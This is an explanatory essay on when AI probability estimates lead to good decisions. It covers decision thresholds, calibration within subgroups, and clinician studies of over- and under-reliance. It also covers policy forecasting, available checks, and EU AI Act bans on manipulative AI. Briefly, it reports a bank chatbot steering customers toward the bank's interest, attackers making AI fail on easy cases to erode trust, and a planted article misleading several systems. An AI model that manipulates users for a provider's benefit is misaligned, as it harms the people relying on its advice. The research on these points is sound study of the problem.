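To be useful, a probability has to lead to the right decision, but it doesn't have to be exactly right. Whether an error in it matters depends on the consequences of each possible mistake, so the same AI estimate can be good enough for one decision and dangerous for another.

### When an error changes the decision

Let C be the cost of acting needlessly and B the benefit of acting when action is needed, both compared with doing nothing. If the chance that action is needed is p, the average gain from acting is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when

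p > C / (C + B)

For the concert organiser, C is the marquee's cost, £700. B is £300, because on a wet day the marquee saves her £1,000 in refunds, minus the £700 she spent on it. The threshold is therefore 700/1,000, or 70%.

Now suppose a medical AI system gives a patient a 95% chance of having a disease, when the true chance is 80%. The table shows four possible treatments, with costs and benefits in arbitrary units:

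| Treatment | C | B | Threshold | Decision at 95% | Decision at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 1 | 9 | 10% | Treat | Treat |
| Drug with serious side effects | 3 | 2 | 60% | Treat | Treat |
| Major operation | 9 | 1 | 90% | Treat | Don't treat |
| Very dangerous operation | 49 | 1 | 98% | Don't treat | Don't treat |

The error changes the decision only if the threshold is between 80% and 95%. With the major operation, the doctor expects an average gain of 0.5 units, but the patient faces an average loss of 1 unit. Because of the 15-point error, the doctor believes the chance of operating on a healthy person is 5% when it is 20%.

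A good test can make the error harmless. Suppose a biopsy is always accurate but reduces the gain by 0.2 units. At 95%, having the biopsy first gains 0.75 units on average, compared with 0.5 from operating immediately. At 80%, it gains 0.6, which is better than doing nothing. The doctor should order the biopsy whichever probability is right.

An AI system's probability doesn't determine how much weight to give the harms and benefits of a decision. Two patients with the same chance of disease may reasonably choose differently if one fears surgery more.

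### Why good average calibration may not be enough

A system can be calibrated overall but wrong about a particular group. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 800 of them have it. Of the 900 patients under 75, 756 (84%) have the disease, but only 44 of the 100 older patients do. A doctor who treats anyone with a probability above 60% would treat all the older patients, even though their rate of disease is only 44%. Checking the system's record separately for each age group would reveal this, but every patient also belongs to many narrower groups, which have fewer past cases to check.

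A system can also become miscalibrated when people use it in a new place. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue that people who rely too much on AI may be neglecting base rates. They apply Bayes' rule to an AI system's warnings, as in the earlier breast cancer example. Suppose 90% of people with a disease get a warning, and so do 10% of people without it. In a specialist hospital where half the patients have the disease, a warning is right 90% of the time. In a general clinic where 10% have it, the same warning is right 50% of the time. This correction assumes that the 90% and 10% rates are the same in both places, but they may differ if the clinic's patients have milder symptoms.

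### Risks too rare to check

Past records provide little evidence about the risk of very rare disasters. If the chance of disaster in each case is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n cases without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. To support a claim that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, someone would need about 30,000 comparable cases without a disaster. If one disaster had occurred, they would need about 47,000 cases in total.

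Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would bring a benefit of 999 units if it prevented a disaster. The precaution is then worth taking if the risk of disaster is above a threshold of 0.1%. If an AI system puts the risk at 0.01%, the precaution doesn't seem worth taking. But if the system's record consists of 1,000 cases without a disaster, the risk could be as high as 0.3%, well above the threshold.

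A developer might defend the lower figure by pointing to two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. Both would fail in 1 case in 10,000, but only if their failures were unrelated. If a tenth of the first safeguard's failures had a cause that also disabled the second, both would fail in at least 1 case in 1,000.

### How doctors use AI scores

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how wrong scores affect doctors and whether hiding those scores helps. They asked 259 clinicians to treat the patients in nine written cases, based on real patients hospitalised with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition had its own standard treatment.

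The clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, an AI system scored each condition from 0 to 100. Half of these cases included scores that a filter had marked as potentially harmful. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. For the other group, the system replaced the marked scores with a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for the marked conditions:

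| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated when not needed | Not treated when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI scores, mostly wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The wrong scores made clinicians less accurate. Hiding them eliminated the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed they understood that it wasn't. Jabbour and colleagues note that, for these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving a needless one. In the threshold, B is then large compared with C, so a doctor should treat even at fairly low probabilities.

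A real filter would probably do worse, because it wouldn't have the diagnoses that the researchers used to hide every wrong score. Only about 11% of the scores they hid were right. But the 78 clinicians who had used such tools before returned to their usual accuracy when the scores were hidden. They also differed from the others in age and profession, so experience may not be the reason.

AI advice can also change doctors' confidence without changing their decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who saw an AI system's output changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings, usually upwards, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking a second time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries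 Lesion Detection*, dentists and students became more confident with AI help in both their right and wrong readings of tooth decay, which made their confidence a poorer guide to whether a reading was right. Specialist radiologists' confidence still distinguished right from wrong readings more clearly.

Good AI advice can help more often than it harms. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI help. Accuracy fell with AI help in only 0.6% of observations and improved more often.

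Doctors don't always add much to the AI system's own answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials with language models. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Most of this evidence comes from written cases. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of the evidence as low for better diagnosis and very low for referrals and testing.

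Clinicians want AI systems to hand doubtful cases over to them. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), 67.4% of clinicians said they would not permit an AI agent to prescribe drugs unless it stopped and asked a clinician whenever its calibrated confidence fell below a threshold. Only 5.3% thought AI companies should set that threshold. They have reason to be wary of companies setting it, because a company may care more about avoiding interruptions than avoiding wrong prescriptions. But Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that handing over a case can itself affect the clinician's judgement.

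### AI forecasts in public policy

The evidence is weaker for policy decisions. ForecastBench and FutureEval include questions that governments care about, such as armed conflict, but they score forecasts rather than the decisions officials base on them.

The contests can still show when the choice of forecaster would matter. In summer 2026, FutureEval's results were compatible with the bots giving anything from about 56% to 64% where the professionals gave 60%. A ministry with a threshold of 30% or 80% would make the same decision whichever forecaster it used. With a threshold of 62%, its decision might depend on the forecaster, but a mistake so close to the threshold loses little compared with what is at stake. If C is £62 million, B is £38 million and the true chance is 60%, acting loses £2 million on average.

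This reassurance applies only to questions like those in the contest. Ministers often need to know what will happen if they adopt a policy, and AI systems have had more trouble with such conditional questions. Ministers may also face a kind of crisis with few precedents, so nobody has a record to check.

Acting on forecasts can also make their accuracy harder to measure. Suppose a system correctly gives each of 100 planned attacks an 80% chance of going ahead if the government does nothing. The government responds to every warning and prevents half of the 80 attacks that would have happened. Only 40 take place, so a simple calibration check would make the system look overconfident. Where officials ignore some warnings, they could score only those, but they probably ignored the ones that seemed least credible, so the results may not apply to the rest.

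In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, participants agreed with the AI system's recommendation 59% of the time, or 57% when it came with an explanation of its fairness. The difference could easily be due to chance. The figures include agreement whether or not the AI was right, so they don't show whether participants trusted it too much.

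### What the available checks can detect

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the place where the system is used | Regular overconfidence | Rare disasters, a single lie, withheld detail |
| Coherence tests | Answers that contradict one another | Answers that are consistent but wrong |
| Independent forecasters | One system's errors or omissions | Errors that they share |
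| Tracing evidence to its source | Fabricated or outdated reports | Bad reasoning from genuine reports |
| Making one's own estimate first | Facts that the system doesn't have | The person's own errors |
| Disclosure of the provider's interests | A motive to mislead | Honest mistakes, and the size of any bias |

A local record can reveal large, common errors fairly quickly. Suppose a hospital logs 50 predictions that the system gave a 95% chance of being right, and decides to investigate if six or more turn out to be wrong. If such predictions are right only 80% of the time, the hospital has about a 95% chance of noticing the problem. If the system is well calibrated, the chance of a false alarm is only about 4%. A log of 50 cases is far too small to check a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000.

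Independent forecasters can reveal what a calibrated sender has left out. But several AI systems may share a base model or read the same planted article, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it seems. Tracing an important report to its source helps guard against fabricated news, particularly when only one outlet has reported it.

Mikhaylova and colleagues propose a way to combine a person's own estimate with the AI's. The user first states how likely the hypothesis is. The system then shows its suggestion and how reliable it is, calculates a combined probability with Bayes' rule, and lets the user see how a different starting estimate would change the result. With the warning system described above, a doctor who starts at 10% ends at 50%, while one who starts at 50% ends at 90%. If the two doctors disagree, they can see that they should discuss the base rate. Mikhaylova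 and colleagues present this as a prototype to test, and warn that making an estimate first can, by itself, lead people to rely on AI too little.

Disclosure of an adviser's interests is more useful for choosing an adviser than for correcting its advice. In the index-fund experiment, people who knew about the bank's interest were no less likely to follow its chatbot.

### Trusting too much or too little

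People can harm themselves by trusting a wrong probability or by ignoring a good one. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* mostly ignored good advice. In 1,384 cases, their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI system's was right, but they switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). In 569 cases, they were right and the AI was wrong, and they kept their own answer in 487 (86%). The AI's advice corrected 139 mistakes and caused up to 82. If they had always copied the AI, they would have corrected 1,384 mistakes and made 569 new ones.

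Whether people trust an AI's answers too much or too little depends partly on the system. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged answers from an agentic version of OpenAI's o3 and from a version without agentic features. They trusted wrong answers at similar rates, 24% for the agentic version and 27% for the other. But they distrusted 5% of the agentic version's right answers (5 of about 109), compared with 53% of the other version's (37 of about 70).

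Stated confidence affects both mistakes. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, then showed them answers from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 points when the AI's confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, but by only 2 points when the reverse was true. Everyone saw both kinds of answer from the same system. The researchers call these conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but they sorted individual answers by whether the confidence fitted, so the experiment shows the value of resolution more than that of calibration.

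Attackers can also try to make people distrust an AI system. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, found that people later relied less on a system if attackers had made it fail on easy cases rather than on random ones.

The argument for relying more on AI is that the alternative is usually another imperfect judgement. If someone who is wrong 25% of the time rejects a system because it is wrong 10% of the time, they will make more mistakes. In the face-judging experiment, most people who had AI help would have done better by copying its answers.

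The case for relying less on an AI's probabilities is that people may stop noticing its mistakes, and that a widely used system can make the same mistake everywhere. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong AI scores reduced accuracy by 12 points. If correct scores raised it by 6, the AI would help on average only if more than two-thirds of its scores were correct. Even then, its mistakes could do more harm than its correct scores did good if the mistakes tended to occur where the stakes were highest.

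A low override rate doesn't show that an AI's probabilities deserve trust, because overrides would also fall if clinicians stopped checking. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, clinicians overrode 87.6% of the AI's diagnoses at first, 33.3% under a new scoring system, and 1.7% when the AI's confidence was 90% to 99%.

A person has the strongest reason to depart from an AI probability when they have relevant information that the system wasn't given. For example, if a doctor knows that a patient has just returned from a region where the disease is common, the doctor should adjust the probability or give the system the new fact, rather than ignore its estimate. Experience may help people judge when to depart from an estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, advanced trainees' odds of following wrong breast-cancer risk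 estimates were less than a tenth of beginners' odds, but only 20 trainees took part.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

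An ordinary error about probability doesn't count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b). The organiser may overestimate small risks, but not because of her age, a disability or her social position. The ban could apply to an insurer whose AI system targets older people with reduced cognitive abilities, an example from the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

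Article 5(1)(a) can protect people with ordinary biases. According to the guidelines, manipulative techniques are typically designed to exploit cognitive biases or other weaknesses. Under *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanation of its rules, nobody has to intend the harm. The recital also says that common commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

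The main obstacle to applying this ban is the harm threshold. If the organiser pays £120 for insurance worth £50, she loses £70 on average, which is unlikely to count as significant. The number of people affected also matters, but the guidelines require a material and significant effect on each individual. A company that used AI to take £70 from each of a million people might therefore escape the ban.

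An overconfident chatbot that wasn't designed to mislead will usually fall outside the rule too. Under the guidelines, incidental false information may not count as deceptive, particularly if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and the system isn't meant for sensitive areas such as health. A marquee company that deliberately exaggerated the chance of rain would have a weaker defence. Even calibrated forecasts might not protect it, because the guidelines cite an EU court ruling that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. In both cases, regulators would still have to show that significant harm had occurred or was reasonably likely.

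Consumer law has no such harm threshold, but it protects only consumers, and the organiser is buying for a business. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, discuss an Italian bank that offered customers unrelated insurance when they took out a loan. The competition authority fined the bank €4.7 million, arguing that this framing led customers to think they had to take both. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that courts may take cognitive biases into account, but that a bias alone doesn't make a practice unfair. There must be proof that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation, which Hinrichs and De Hert consider a rather high bar.

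The exact scope of the AI Act's ban is still uncertain. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under the prohibitions about a year after they took effect in February 2025.
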